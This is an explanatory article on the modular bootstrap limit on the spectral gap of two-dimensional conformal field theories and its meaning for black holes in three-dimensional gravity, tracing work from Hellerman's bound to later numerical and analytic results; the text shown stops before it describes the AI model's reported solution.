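# The exact limit of the simplest modular bootstrap, a black-hole physics problem solved by Claude in November 2026

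## Two-dimensional quantum theories and the black holes they describe

The modular bootstrap is a mathematical technique for testing candidate theories of quantum gravity. It excludes theories in which the lightest massive object would be too heavy. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, an AI model made by Anthropic, found the exact limit of the simplest version of this technique. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) describes this result and one other. The candidate theories describe gravity in a universe with two dimensions of space instead of three, where physicists can translate questions about gravity into questions about a quantum theory without gravity.

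### A quantum theory on a ring

That other theory is a conformal field theory (CFT), a quantum theory whose physics stays the same when one stretches or shrinks space, even by different amounts in different places, as long as angles are preserved. A magnet at the exact temperature where its magnetism sets in behaves this way, because fluctuations of every size look alike. The CFTs in this problem have one dimension of space and one of time. Physicists usually close the space into a ring of length 2π, which makes the possible energies discrete.

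The easiest example has a single field whose value at each point of the ring is an angle, like the hand of a clock. (Its technical name is the compact free boson.) Two whole numbers label the basic states. The number n measures how fast all the hands turn together, which quantum mechanics allows only in whole multiples of a basic amount. The number w counts the full turns that the hand makes as one walks once around the ring. If r is the size of the clock face, in suitable units, each basic state has

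Δ = ½ (n²/r² + w²r²)

and vibrations of the field add whole numbers to this.

Δ is the state's scaling dimension. Every state of a CFT corresponds to an operator, roughly something one could measure at a single point, and Δ determines how the operator's strength changes with scale. On the ring, Δ is also the state's energy, apart from a constant. Excitations move around the ring at the speed of light in either direction, so Δ splits into a right-moving part h and a left-moving part h̄, with Δ = h + h̄. The difference h − h̄ is the spin, which is a whole number in all the theories considered here. For the clock-hand field, the spin is n times w before any vibrations are added.

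The constant in the energy depends on the central charge c, which measures how many degrees of freedom a theory has. One clock-hand field has c = 1, and twenty-four independent ones have c = 24. Interacting theories can have fractional values. Closing space into a ring lowers the energy of the vacuum, the emptiest state, to −c/12, through the same kind of quantum effect that pulls two metal plates together in empty space. *A Universal Inequality for CFT and Quantum Gravity* (Hellerman, 2009) allows the right- and left-movers to have different central charges, which gives a vacuum energy of −1/24 times their sum. When both equal c, this is −c/12, so a state has energy E = Δ − c/12, and a state with zero energy has Δ = c/12.

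Conformal symmetry also groups the states into families. It supplies right-moving raising operators L₋₁, L₋₂, L₋₃ and so on, which increase Δ by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a matching left-moving set. A state that no raising operator produces is called a primary, and the states built from it by raising operators are its descendants. When c is greater than 1, the family of an ordinary primary is as large as possible. The right-moving operators alone then produce as many descendants n steps up as there are ways to write n as a sum of positive whole numbers, which gives 1, 2, 3 and 5 for the first four steps. A primary's h and h̄ determine its whole family, so a list of primaries is enough to describe the whole spectrum.

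The vacuum also has a family, which is slightly smaller because L₋₁ acting on the vacuum gives zero. Its first descendants have Δ = 2 and describe the flow of energy. Every CFT has these descendants, so they can't distinguish one theory from another, and a useful definition of the gap excludes them. The gap, written Δ₁, is the scaling dimension of the lightest primary other than the vacuum.

A two-line calculation gives an upper limit on the gap for the clock-hand field. The rotating state with n = 1 and w = 0 has Δ = 1/(2r²), and the winding state with n = 0 and w = 1 has Δ = r²/2. A bigger clock face, meaning a larger r, lowers the first value and raises the second, but their product is always 1/4. The smaller of the two therefore cannot exceed 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only at r = 1. The modular bootstrap produces upper limits of the same form, but these are harder to find because they must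 hold for every theory with a given c, including theories that nobody has constructed.

### The universe inside the cylinder

Gravity with two dimensions of space seems trivial at first because it has no gravitational waves, and any two solutions of Einstein's equations without matter look the same close up. Witten (2007) recalls this in *Three-Dimensional Gravity Reconsidered* and considers only a negative cosmological constant, which gives empty spacetime constant negative curvature, arguing that this is the only case where anyone knows what solving the quantum theory would mean. With a positive constant, which our own universe may have, nobody has found a mathematically precise quantity to calculate. With a constant of zero, there are no particles to scatter and no black holes.

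Physicists call the negatively curved spacetime three-dimensional anti-de Sitter space, or AdS₃, and write ℓ for its radius of curvature. One can picture it as a solid cylinder with time running along its length. A light ray reaches the wall in a finite time and bounces back, so objects inside have discrete energies, as they would in a box. According to the AdS/CFT correspondence, a well-supported conjecture, a quantum theory of gravity in the interior is equivalent to a two-dimensional CFT on the wall, with the ring around the cylinder as its space. Hellerman's bound on CFTs does not depend on the correspondence, which is needed only to translate the bound into a fact about gravity.

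A forerunner of the correspondence came from J. David Brown and Marc Henneaux, who showed in 1986 that gravity in AdS₃ has the complete symmetry of a two-dimensional CFT, raising operators included. They also found the central charge:

c = 3ℓ/2G

Here G is Newton's constant, which in three dimensions is a length if the speed of light and Planck's constant are set to 1. It sets the distance at which quantum effects in gravity become strong, so the central charge measures the size of the universe relative to that distance. A universe with ℓ = 16G has c = 24, and one a hundred times larger has c = 2400. At large c, quantum effects are weak and Einstein's classical equations should be a good approximation.

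In the classical theory, ℓ/G can take any value. Witten concludes that it cannot vary continuously in the quantum theory, because the central charge is constant along any continuous family of CFTs, by a theorem of Alexander Zamolodchikov. Gravity of this kind can therefore make sense only at particular values of ℓ/G.

States in the CFT also correspond to states in the gravity theory. The vacuum corresponds to empty AdS₃, and its descendants correspond to ripples of the geometry that exist only at the wall. These ripples, called boundary gravitons, are all that is left of gravitational waves in three dimensions. Any other primary corresponds to an object of mass Δ/ℓ in the middle of the cylinder. Its descendants describe the same object in motion or with boundary gravitons around it.

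### Where the black holes begin

In 1992, Máximo Bañados, Claudio Teitelboim and Jorge Zanelli found that this theory has black holes, which was surprising because so little happens in it classically. These BTZ black holes exist only above a certain mass, for a geometrical reason.

In two dimensions of space, a mass at rest removes a wedge from its surroundings, so that space closes up into a cone with the mass at the tip. At large c, the total angle around a spinless object of dimension Δ is 2π√(1 − 12Δ/c). This is a full circle at Δ = 0, half a circle at Δ = c/16, and zero at Δ = c/12. Above Δ = c/12 the square root is not real, so there is no cone solution. The solution to Einstein's equations is instead a BTZ black hole, whose horizon length starts at zero and grows with the mass. Substituting c = 3ℓ/2G into Δ = c/12 gives the lightest black hole a mass of 1/(8G).

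The threshold is thus the state of zero energy on the ring. Quantum effects shift it slightly, and Perlmutter (2026), in *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics*, counts a primary as heavy once its Δ exceeds (c − 1)/12. The 1 is subtracted to account for the descendants. At each step in energy, a primary has as many descendants as one clock-hand field has vibrations, and those vibrations have a vacuum energy of −1/12. Removing this from the total of −c/12 leaves −(c − 1)/12 for the primaries. The difference hardly matters when c is in the thousands.

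A black hole also has an entropy, equal to the length of its horizon divided by 4G, which is the logarithm of its number of quantum states. For a BTZ black hole without spin, the entropy is 2π√(c(Δ − c/12)/3), which is zero at the threshold. Above the threshold the number of states soon becomes enormous, which is hard to explain in a theory that has no gravitational waves and in which spacetime is locally the same everywhere. The CFT does have that many states. John Cardy had derived a formula for the density of states at very high energy in any two-dimensional CFT. When the two central charges are equal, the density grows as the exponential of 2π√(cΔ/3), and this exponent matches the black hole's entropy when Δ is far above c/12.

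### Pure gravity

Pure gravity is a hypothetical theory with gravity and nothing else. It must contain more than empty space and boundary gravitons because, as Hellerman points out, a CFT with c above 1 must have infinitely many primaries. The only other objects that Einstein's equations allow without matter are black holes. The CFT for pure gravity would therefore have a vacuum with its descendants, no other primary until Δ reaches about c/12, and many black-hole states from there up. Solving pure gravity means finding a CFT with that spectrum.

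Witten proposed candidates at c = 24k, with k a whole number, where the right-moving and left-moving halves of the theory might separate completely. He arrived at these values by rewriting gravity as a gauge theory, using what he called "a small sleight of hand in the choice of the gauge group". Within one half, the lightest primary above the vacuum can have dimension at most k + 1, and if its dimension is exactly k + 1, that determines the number of states at every level. The black-hole threshold for one half is c/24, which equals k. The first primaries of such an "extremal" theory therefore lie one unit above the threshold, and Witten interpreted them as black holes.

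At k = 1 a theory with this spectrum exists. Igor Frenkel, James Lepowsky and Arne Meurman built it in the 1980s from twenty-four fields like the clock-hand one, but with only right-movers, arranged on the Leech lattice, a highly symmetrical array of points in twenty-four dimensions. These fields have 24 primaries of dimension 1, which are too light to be black holes, and the construction uses a reflection symmetry to remove them. The resulting theory has 196,884 operators of dimension 2. *Three-dimensional AdS gravity and extremal CFTs at c=8m* (2007) explains that one of them is a descendant of the vacuum and the other 196,883 are primaries. The number 196,883 is also the size of the smallest non-trivial representation of the monster, the largest of the sporadic finite groups. Counting these primaries as black-hole states gives an entropy of log 196,883, about 12.19. The horizon formula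 for one half predicts 4π, about 12.57, which is close for a universe whose radius is only sixteen times G.

Nobody knew in 2007 whether extremal theories exist for any larger k, and gravity becomes weak and classical when k is large. The evidence since then has been discouraging. *Bootstrapping Pure Quantum Gravity in AdS3* (2016) concludes that, if the two halves separate, pure gravity may not exist in a weakly curved AdS₃. But the separation is a strong assumption. It also changes the meaning of the gap, since one half can be excited while the other stays in its vacuum, so the whole theory has a gap of c/24 + 1, well below c/12 for large c. There is no reason to expect a general theory of gravity to split this way, and the question about the gap is more useful without the assumption.

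### How large can the gap be?

The flagship question of the modular bootstrap, as Perlmutter calls it, is how large Δ₁ can be at a given central charge c greater than 1, and what limit the largest Δ₁/c approaches as c goes to infinity. The question covers all two-dimensional CFTs that are unitary (their probabilities are never negative) and have a discrete list of energies.

Dividing by c makes sense because the black-hole threshold grows in proportion to c. The gap in known theories grows the same way, given the right definition of a primary. Under the ordinary definition, a theory of c clock-hand fields has a gap of at most 1, because each field's rate of change is a primary with Δ = 1. But these theories have a much larger symmetry, and a theorem shows that if only the primaries of that symmetry are counted, a typical theory of this family has a gap near c/(2πe), or about c/17. Perlmutter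 cites this theorem as a rough guide to the general case.

Cardy's formula cannot answer the question because it holds only at sufficiently high energy and does not specify how high. Hellerman objected that no measurement at a given energy could ever contradict it. For example, the formula could not rule out a theory of gravity with nothing in it below a thousand times the mass of the lightest black hole. An upper bound on Δ₁ can rule out such a theory because it applies to one state at a definite energy.

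Hellerman proved the first general upper bound of this type, for theories with no purely right-moving or purely left-moving primaries. With equal central charges, the bound is Δ₁ < c/6 + 0.474. In gravitational terms, every such theory in a large AdS₃ universe must contain a particle or black hole with a mass of at most about 1/(4G), twice the mass of the lightest BTZ black hole. This rules out the proposal with the thousandfold gap, whatever matter or forces it includes. The bound still allows pure gravity, which needs a gap of only c/12.

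If the ratio of the true maximum to c approached a limit below 1/12 at large c, every theory of weak gravity in AdS₃ would have to contain particles lighter than its black holes, and pure gravity would be impossible in any large universe. If the limit were above 1/12, a consistent CFT could lack even the lightest black holes, at least at some large values of c. That would be strange, because Einstein's equations have black hole solutions at every mass from the threshold up. Most specialists have long expected exactly 1/12. Perlmutter lists the best known upper bounds at large c as about c/8.5, which is proved, and c/9.1, which is extrapolated from computer calculations. Both allow a ratio above 1/12.

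An upper bound of this kind can rule out spectra, but a spectrum that satisfies it may still belong to no theory, because a CFT has to meet more conditions than any one technique imposes. The fewer conditions a technique uses, the further its best bound may lie above the true maximum. This applies to Claude's result, which concerns the simplest version of the modular bootstrap.

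## How the modular bootstrap limits the gap

A limit that covers theories nobody has constructed has to start from something they all share. Every two-dimensional CFT has a partition function, a sum over all its states in which a state of energy E has the weight e^(−βE):

Z(β) = Σ N(E) e^(−βE)

N(E) is the number of states with energy E, and β is the inverse temperature, 1/T. At low temperatures β is large, and almost all of the sum comes from the vacuum. At high temperatures β is small, the weights fall off slowly with energy, and the sum depends on high-energy states.

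### One torus, two descriptions

In quantum theory, a temperature corresponds to a loop in time. To calculate Z(β), one runs the theory for an imaginary time β and joins the end to the beginning. Space is already a ring of length 2π, so space and time together form a torus, which is a rectangle with sides 2π and β whose opposite edges are glued together.

The rectangle looks the same whichever side one takes to be space. If space is the side of length β, then time is the side of length 2π. The physics of a CFT doesn't change when one enlarges everything by the same factor, so one can multiply both sides by 2π/β. That restores the ring to length 2π and makes the time loop 4π²/β long. Both descriptions belong to the same torus and must give the same sum:

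Z(β) = Z(4π²/β)

This is the simplest case of modular invariance, the requirement that Z be the same for every equivalent description of the torus. It pairs each low temperature with a high one. In a theory with c = 24, the vacuum has energy −2 and contributes e^(8π), about 82 billion, to Z at β = 4π. The partner temperature, β = π, is four times as high, and the vacuum contributes only e^(2π), about 535. Since Z is the same at both temperatures, it must still be at least 82 billion, so excited states have to supply nearly all of it. Cardy's formula for the number of very heavy states comes from the same comparison at extreme temperatures.

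Enough heavier states could add up to the same total, so the comparison alone does not limit the gap. A limit requires using several temperatures at once, or several derivatives at one temperature.

### Turning the symmetry into a test

Moving both sides of the equation to the left gives each state a contribution of its own:

F_E(β) = e^(−βE) − e^(−4π²E/β)

The vacuum's contribution plus the sum of N(E) F_E(β) over all other states must be zero at every β. The energies and the counts N(E) are unknown, but in a unitary theory no count is negative.

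The tool for exploiting this is a linear functional, a rule that turns a function of β into a number, such that the number for a sum of functions is the sum of their numbers. The value of the function at β = 5 is one example, and its slope at β = 2π is another. So is any combination of such operations with fixed coefficients. Applying a functional α to the equation gives

α(F_vac) + Σ N(E) α(F_E) = 0

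Suppose that α is positive on the vacuum and nonnegative on every state at or above some proposed gap. If a theory had that gap, the left side would be a positive number plus nonnegative numbers, so it could not equal zero. Therefore, no theory can have a gap that large or larger.

A single functional rules out infinitely many spectra in this way, without requiring the counts. Failing to find a suitable functional proves nothing, since a wider search might find one. Benjamin, Langhoff and colleagues (2026) call the search for functionals the dual method in *Constraining the spectral gap of 2d CFTs just above c=1*. They pair it with a "primal" method, in which a computer searches directly for lists of states that nearly satisfy the equation. The primal search shows roughly where solutions stop, but it can neither prove that a theory exists nor rigorously exclude one.

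### Hellerman's two derivatives

Hellerman's bound needs only the first and third derivatives at β = 2π. At that temperature the torus is square, and swapping space and time leaves β unchanged. Cardy had earlier used conditions at this point to estimate scaling dimensions in special cases.

If one writes β = 2πe^s, the exchange of β and 4π²/β becomes the exchange of s and −s. Z is then an even function of s, so its odd derivatives with respect to s all vanish at s = 0. With x = 2πE, a single state contributes

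−x e^(−x) to the first derivative, and

−x(x² − 3x + 1) e^(−x) to the third.

Each of these must sum to zero over all states. The vacuum has negative energy, so the first-derivative condition requires states of positive energy to balance it. These states can be arbitrarily heavy if there are enough of them. The third-derivative condition prevents them all from being very heavy, because the factor x² − 3x + 1 gives heavy states extra weight. Enough very heavy states to balance the vacuum in the first derivative would outweigh it in the third.

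To make this precise, let x₀ be the vacuum's value of x, which is −πc/6. Multiply the first-derivative condition by x₀² − 3x₀ + 1, subtract it from the third-derivative condition, and the result factorises:

Σ N x (x − x₀)(x + x₀ − 3) e^(−x) = 0

The vacuum drops out, since x − x₀ is zero for it. For a state with x greater than 3 − x₀, all the factors are positive. If every excited state were that heavy, the sum would be positive, which is a contradiction. At least one excited state must therefore have x no greater than 3 − x₀, which means an energy of at most c/12 + 3/(2π). Its scaling dimension is its height above the vacuum energy of −c/12, so

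Δ ≤ c/6 + 3/(2π) ≈ c/6 + 0.477

The slope is 1/6 because the critical energy is, apart from a small constant, the vacuum energy with its sign reversed, so the lightest excited state can be about as far above zero as the vacuum is below it.

For c = 4 the limit is Δ ≤ 1.144, and no other combination of these two derivatives can lower it. A made-up spectrum with a vacuum, about 544.5 states at Δ = 1.144 and nothing else satisfies both conditions, so no functional built from them can exclude it. A real theory would need a whole number of states, but the test requires only that the number is not negative. Lowering the limit requires higher derivatives, and each odd order adds an independent condition.

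### Removing the descendants

This calculation counts every state, including descendants. Since the vacuum always has a descendant with Δ = 2, the limit gives no information once it exceeds 2, which happens at c = 9.135. A large universe with weak gravity needs a much larger c, so Hellerman rewrote the partition function in terms of primaries alone.

The raising operators that generate descendants form the Virasoro algebra, the symmetry that every two-dimensional CFT has. Above c = 1, the right-moving descendants of an ordinary primary multiply its weight by

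1 + e^(−β) + 2e^(−2β) + 3e^(−3β) + 5e^(−4β) + …

and the left-moving ones multiply it by the same series again. Every ordinary primary has this factor, so one can divide it out. It is also, apart from a vacuum energy, the partition function for the vibrations of one clock-hand field, and mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century how it changes under the exchange of β and 4π²/β. In terms of t = β/2π, the exchange takes t to 1/t, and after the division the following quantity must stay the same:

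√t [ e^(2πt(c−1)/12) (1 − e^(−2πt))² + Σ e^(−2πt(Δ − (c−1)/12)) ]

The sum runs over all primaries except the vacuum, which has its own term. The squared bracket in that term removes the descendants that other primaries have but the vacuum lacks.

Benjamin and colleagues work with this reduced form. Hellerman kept the common factor and differentiated it too, which is more laborious but gives the same bound. In the reduced form, with y = 2π(Δ − (c−1)/12), a primary contributes

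−(y − 1/2) e^(−y) to the first derivative, and

−(y³ − (9/2)y² + (13/4)y − 1/8) e^(−y) to the third.

From here the argument runs as before. One combines the two conditions so that the vacuum's contribution cancels, and each remaining primary then contributes e^(−y) times a cubic polynomial in y. The polynomial is positive above its largest root, so at least one primary must lie at or below that root. As c grows, the root approaches

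Δ = c/6 + 2/π − 1/6 + 2/(e^(2π) − 1) ≈ c/6 + 0.4737

Hellerman also proved that this straight line lies above the exact root for every c greater than 1, so Δ₁ < c/6 + 0.4737 holds in small universes as well as large ones.

Each part of the constant can be traced to its source. Without descendants, the vacuum energy to reflect is −(c−1)/12 instead of −c/12, which lowers the result by 1/6. The √t changes the polynomials and turns 3/(2π) into 4/(2π), or 2/π. The last term, about 0.004, comes from the vacuum's missing descendants.

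Hellerman excluded theories with purely left-moving or purely right-moving primaries because these primaries are also missing descendants, which changes the form of their contributions. He expected these theories to have smaller gaps in any case, because their extra symmetry tends to come with light states.

Hellerman left open whether c/6 was the best possible slope. In every pair of a gravity theory and a CFT known in 2009, the number of primaries below the limit grew without bound as c increased, so the limit looked loose. But the examples that suggested a slope half as large, such as Witten's theories with separate halves, had so much special structure that they might not represent the general case.

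### A larger symmetry and a floor

Some CFTs have more symmetry than the Virasoro algebra. In a theory of c clock-hand fields, each field has its own right-moving and left-moving raising operators, and physicists call the combined symmetry U(1)^c × U(1)^c. The families are larger, and fewer states count as primaries. The common factor is now the vibrations of c fields, whose vacuum energy of c × (−1/12) accounts for all of the theory's −c/12. Dividing it out leaves

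t^(c/2) [ 1 + Σ e^(−2πtΔ) ]

which must again stay the same when t becomes 1/t. Here the vacuum contributes just 1, because none of its descendants are missing, and c appears only in the power of t. In the Virasoro equation, the power is always 1/2, and c appears in the exponentials. The vacuum's term there grows rapidly with t, as does that of any primary lighter than (c−1)/12.

The two equations therefore give different limits from the same derivatives. With the first and third derivatives, the limit for many clock-hand fields is close to (c + 3)/(2π), so its slope is about 1/6.28 instead of 1/6. *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* (2019) studies both problems and calls the best bound Δ_U(c) with the larger symmetry and Δ_V(c) with Virasoro symmetry alone.

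At c = 1, the power t^(c/2) is √t, as in the Virasoro equation. This match limits how low a bound on the gap the functional method can prove. Raising every scaling dimension of a single clock-hand field, including its vacuum at zero, by (c−1)/12 gives a list that satisfies the Virasoro equation for central charge c without a Virasoro vacuum.

A functional that excludes a gap of (c−1)/12 or less would have to be positive or zero on every state in this list. Its values on the list must add up to zero, so each value would have to be zero. For a functional built from derivatives at t = 1, the value on a primary is an exponential times a polynomial in Δ. A polynomial with infinitely many zeros is zero everywhere, so the functional would also be zero on the vacuum and exclude nothing. Benjamin and colleagues use the same list to show that their dual method cannot push the bound below (c−1)/12.

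For large c, the best limit from Virasoro symmetry and this method must then have a slope between 1/12, the slope of the black-hole threshold, and Hellerman's 1/6.

### What the spinless version leaves out

The argument so far uses only energies, and physicists call this version the spinless modular bootstrap. It uses fewer conditions than the other versions, so it is presumably the "simplest version" in Anthropic's description of Claude's result.

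If we rotate the ring by an angle θ before joining the end of the time loop to the beginning to form the torus, a state of spin j picks up a factor e^(iθj), so the partition function depends on spin as well as energy. *High-dimensional sphere packing and the modular bootstrap* (2020) calls θ an angular potential. The spinless version sets θ = 0, which merges all spins with the same energy into a single count.

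The spinless equation leaves out two kinds of information. Spins must be whole numbers because a rotation by a full turn changes nothing, but the equation doesn't include this requirement. It also imposes the symmetry under exchanging space and time only on rectangular tori, although the symmetry must hold on twisted ones too.

A single clock-hand field shows how much this can matter. Its gap cannot exceed 1/2, as its formula for Δ shows directly. Using the first and third derivatives of the equation for the larger symmetry, one gets a limit of 0.587 at c = 1. Higher derivatives can bring that down a little, but never to 1/2, because of the following list of scaling dimensions:

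Δ = (a² + ab + b²)/√3

with one primary for each pair of whole numbers a and b, positive, negative or zero. These values are half the squared distances between points in a triangular grid, and the list satisfies the spinless equation at every temperature. The pair a = b = 0 is the vacuum. The next value is 1/√3, about 0.577, and six primaries share it. No spinless functional can rule out a gap of 0.577, although no clock-hand field has one.

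The six primaries show that the list does not come from a real clock-hand theory. In a real one, spin is n times w, and a state with both n and w nonzero has Δ of at least 1. Below 1, a primary must either rotate without winding or wind without rotating, so at most four can share the same Δ, two with opposite rotations and two with opposite windings. Requiring whole-number counts would not rule out the list, since six is a whole number. Including spin does help, and *Free partition functions and an averaged holographic duality* (2020) proves that the spinning bootstrap gives the sharp bound for this symmetry at c = 1.

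The spinning version gives stronger limits because it has more conditions to combine and a weaker requirement on the functional. Up to third order, a theory with left–right mirror symmetry has three independent conditions instead of two. The functional must be positive or zero on every permitted primary, but a primary of spin j has Δ of at least |j|, so at high spins the requirement covers only large values of Δ. The vacuum's missing descendants also separate by spin. Expanding (1 − e^(−2πt))² gives 1 − 2e^(−2πt) + e^(−4πt), and the middle term splits into one subtraction at spin 1 and one at spin −1.

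Spinning bounds take more computing time. For theories with the larger symmetry, *Free partition functions and an averaged holographic duality* reports that useful spinning bounds were out of reach for c much above 15, because larger values of c need more derivatives. For theories with Virasoro symmetry, the weaker spinless equation may lose little at large c, because *The Geometry of the Modular Bootstrap* (2023) finds that requiring whole-number spins tightens the spinless bounds noticeably at c = 12 but hardly at large c.

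### Counting in whole numbers

Both the spinless and the spinning versions normally allow fractional counts, such as the 544.5 states in the made-up spectrum at c = 4. Requiring whole numbers is difficult because the average of two spectra with whole-number counts can have fractional counts, and a linear functional that allows both spectra must also allow their average.

Benjamin and colleagues get around this by counting the primaries of one spin whose Δ lies in a chosen window. They look for a functional that is at least 1 on every primary inside the window and at least 0 on every permitted primary outside it. The sum of its values over the whole spectrum is then at least the number of primaries in the window. By the bootstrap equation, that sum equals minus the functional's value on the vacuum, which is known, so it gives an upper limit on the number. A second functional, at most 1 inside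 the window and at most 0 outside, gives a lower limit. If the limits are 2.3 and 2.8, for example, the proposed gap is impossible, because the number of primaries must be whole. They vary the width of the window to get the strongest limit. Very close to c = 1, their best windows run from Δ = 1 to somewhere between 9 and 16.

Requiring whole-number counts strengthens the limits most when the counts are small, as they are very close to c = 1, where the improvement is dramatic. At large c the counts are enormous. The calculation that gave 544.5 states gives about 1.3 trillion when repeated at c = 24, and rounding that to a whole number would hardly move the limit. *Modular Bootstrap Revisited* (2016) likewise argues that whole-number counts seem to make no practical difference at large c, because the largest number of primaries allowed at the gap grows exponentially with c.

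Even with spin and whole numbers, the partition function on a torus only lists states and carries no information about how strongly they interact. *Modular Bootstrap Revisited* suggests adding conditions from correlations between operators, or from surfaces with more than one hole. Perlmutter sees the method's generality as another limitation, because a bound that covers every unitary CFT also covers highly structured theories that may have no ordinary gravitational description. Such theories could have larger gaps than any theory with the usual kind of black holes.

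## The search for the best spinless bound, 2013 to 2026

Hellerman's slope of 1/6 came from two derivatives, and adding more derivatives can only lower the limit. Physicists added more between 2013 and 2019, using increasingly fast computer methods. They learned that the best spinless slope is well below 1/6, but they did not find its exact value.

### Up to the forty-third derivative

Friedan and Keller (2013), in *Constraints on 2d CFT partition functions*, extended the calculation from third order to forty-third. Each functional built from derivatives corresponds to a polynomial in Δ that must be nonnegative at every Δ above the proposed gap Δ₁. These infinitely many conditions reduce to one, because a polynomial is nonnegative above Δ₁ exactly when it equals a sum of squares plus (Δ − Δ₁) times another sum of squares. Existing software can search through such sums using semidefinite programming,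 a standard type of optimisation. For each proposed gap, the software maximises the functional's value on the vacuum, and a positive result excludes the gap.

In small universes the limit soon stops changing as the order increases. At c = 2 it falls from 0.788 at third order to 0.739 at fifteenth, and the next twenty-eight orders don't change the third decimal. At c = 50 the limit is 8.8 at third order, 7.43 at fifteenth, 7.01 at twenty-seventh and 6.78 at forty-third, where it is still falling. Friedan and Keller estimated that it would settle near 6.7. The method cannot give a limit below (c−1)/12, which is about 4.08 at c = 50.

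### Why the order of the limits matters

The improvement at c = 50 disappears at very large c. Friedan and Keller showed that for any fixed number of derivatives, the slope returns to 1/6 as c grows.

The reason is a symmetry. As before, y = 2π(Δ − (c−1)/12), which is negative for the vacuum and zero near the black-hole threshold. When c is large, the values of y that matter are large too, and each derivative with respect to the logarithm of β mostly just multiplies a state's contribution by −y. Odd derivatives then produce odd powers of y, so the resulting polynomial is almost exactly odd, meaning that its value at −y is minus its value at y. The best functional is zero on the vacuum, so its polynomial must also be zero at the mirror-image point, Δ ≈ c/6, which is as far above y = 0 as the vacuum is below it. If the polynomial changes sign there, it is negative just below that point, and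 the functional cannot exclude any smaller gap. A polynomial could also touch zero there without changing sign, but Friedan and Keller found that its small even part would then push it below zero nearby.

That even part also makes a better slope possible. It carries a factor of 1/c, but it grows with the degree of the polynomial, so it stays important only if the number of derivatives rises along with c. Finding the true slope therefore requires letting the number of derivatives go to infinity at each c before increasing c. The fraction c/(c + N) shows how much the order of the limits can matter, since it approaches 1 if c grows while N stays fixed, and 0 if N grows while c stays fixed.

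In 2016, *Modular Bootstrap Revisited* took the limits in the right order. It raised the derivative order to 183 and extrapolated to infinite order separately at each c. The slope of the extrapolated bound decreases steadily as c grows and drops below 1/9 at about c = 75.5. Because the bound cannot fall below (c−1)/12, the paper conjectured that the slope approaches a limit of at least 1/12 and less than 1/9. But larger c requires more derivatives, so the extrapolation was reliable only up to about c = 100, which corresponds to a universe with a radius of about 67G.

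The paper also found that, at large c, the coefficients of the best functionals resembled those of a smooth average over many temperatures. Derivatives at the single temperature β = 2π are therefore poorly suited to constructing these functionals, which would explain why the calculation needs so many derivatives.

Adding other conditions lowered the limit mainly at small c. With spin included, *Modular Bootstrap Revisited* found numerically that the limit is c/6 + 1/3 for c between 1 and 4. At c = 2 this gives 2/3, compared with 0.739 without spin, and a theory of two fields whose values lie on a circle has a gap of exactly 2/3. The calculation did not settle whether spin lowers the slope at large c. Fitzpatrick and Li (2023), in *Improving Modular Bootstrap Bounds with Integrality*, required the counts of states to be whole numbers, which lowered the limit slightly for c close to 1.

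### Solving for the spectrum instead

Afkhami-Jeddi, Hartman and Tajdini (2019), in *Fast Conformal Bootstrap and Constraints on 3d Gravity*, reached c = 1800. They first searched for a list of states, then derived the functional from it.

Using P odd derivatives, where P is even, gives P conditions. A list with P/2 different scaling dimensions above the vacuum also has P unknowns, namely the dimensions and the number of states at each. Newton's method can solve these equations by starting from a guess and correcting it repeatedly. The simplest example of such a list is the made-up spectrum with 544.5 states at Δ = 1.144, which has one level and satisfies two conditions, although it counts all states and not just primaries. With six conditions at c = 12, the list has three levels, at about 2.13, 3.43 and 5.13.

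Such a list need not belong to any real theory, but it leads to a rigorous bound. One uses it to construct the functional whose polynomial crosses zero at the lowest level and touches zero without crossing at each of the others. One then checks whether the polynomial is nonnegative everywhere above the lowest level. If it is, no theory has a gap larger than that level. As with the made-up spectrum, no other functional of the same order gives a better bound.

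Newton's method fails if the first guess is poor. Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues noticed that a graph of the levels, from lowest to highest, keeps almost the same shape as P increases. They could therefore solve a small system, stretch the solution, and use it as the first guess for a larger system. This took them beyond order 4,500 in several hours on a laptop for each value of c. They roughly estimated that semidefinite programming would need at least ten million processor hours for the same calculation.

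With that many derivatives, the limit had almost stopped changing at each c between 300 and 700. They extrapolated the small remaining change to infinite order and only then fitted a curve in c, which avoided the false slope of 1/6. The best fit, with a natural logarithm, was

Δ₁ᵐᵃˣ ≈ c/9.08 + 0.439 log c − 0.896

This formula agreed with their results at c = 900 and c = 1800, which they had left out of the fit, to within 4 and 20 parts per million respectively. Two simpler formulas gave slopes of 1/9.01 and 1/9.04 but fitted less well. The result is usually quoted as c/9.1. It is strong numerical evidence but not a proof, because a calculation at finite c cannot rule out a further drop in the slope at larger c.

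The calculation also gave strict bounds at individual values of c. The strongest, relative to c, was Δ₁ ≤ c/8.956 at c = 1800, or about 201, compared with a black-hole threshold of 150. Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues concluded that the spinless bootstrap is apparently too weak to decide whether pure gravity exists. Their algorithm doesn't extend to the spinning version in any obvious way, because the best list in that version no longer has half as many levels as conditions.

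### A functional made of integrals

In the computed lists for c = 500, a long run of levels was spaced one unit apart, on a line that would start at (c + 4)/8 = 63. Only the lowest levels fell noticeably below this line, and the fitted formula gives about 56.9 for the first.

Two months later, *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* explained where the line comes from and used it to prove the first improvement on Hellerman's slope without numerical extrapolation. The explanation starts from a different problem, in which four identical operators of dimension Δ_φ sit on a line. Dalimil Mazáč had found exact functionals for this problem in 2016. The operators can be paired in two ways, and both must give the same answer, which limits the gap between the vacuum and the lightest other state that a pair can produce. The largest possible gap is exactly 2Δ_φ + 1, which free fermions achieve.

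Folding the torus turns the modular bootstrap into almost the same problem. Rotate the rectangle by half a turn about its centre and treat any two points that change places as one. The result is a pillow with four corners and two copies of the CFT on its surface, and each corner acts like an operator of dimension c/8. A single number z between 0 and 1 describes the positions of the corners. It is near 0 at low temperature, near 1 at high temperature, and 1/2 for the square torus. Exchanging space and time replaces z with 1 − z. Because there are two copies of the theory, a state of dimension Δ appears in the line problem with dimension 2Δ. The limit 2Δ_φ + 1 therefore becomes 2Δ ≤ c/4 + 1, or

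Δ ≤ (c + 4)/8

The two problems group descendants differently, so this translation is not yet a proof. For a proof, the paper applied the exact functional directly to the modular equation. The functional multiplies the difference between the two sides of the equation by fixed weights and integrates over z, without taking derivatives. Part of the integral runs from 1/2 to 1, and part runs through complex values of z, where the equation still holds. The functional's value on a primary crosses zero at Δ = (c + 4)/8, touches zero at that value plus each positive integer, and is positive between these zeros.

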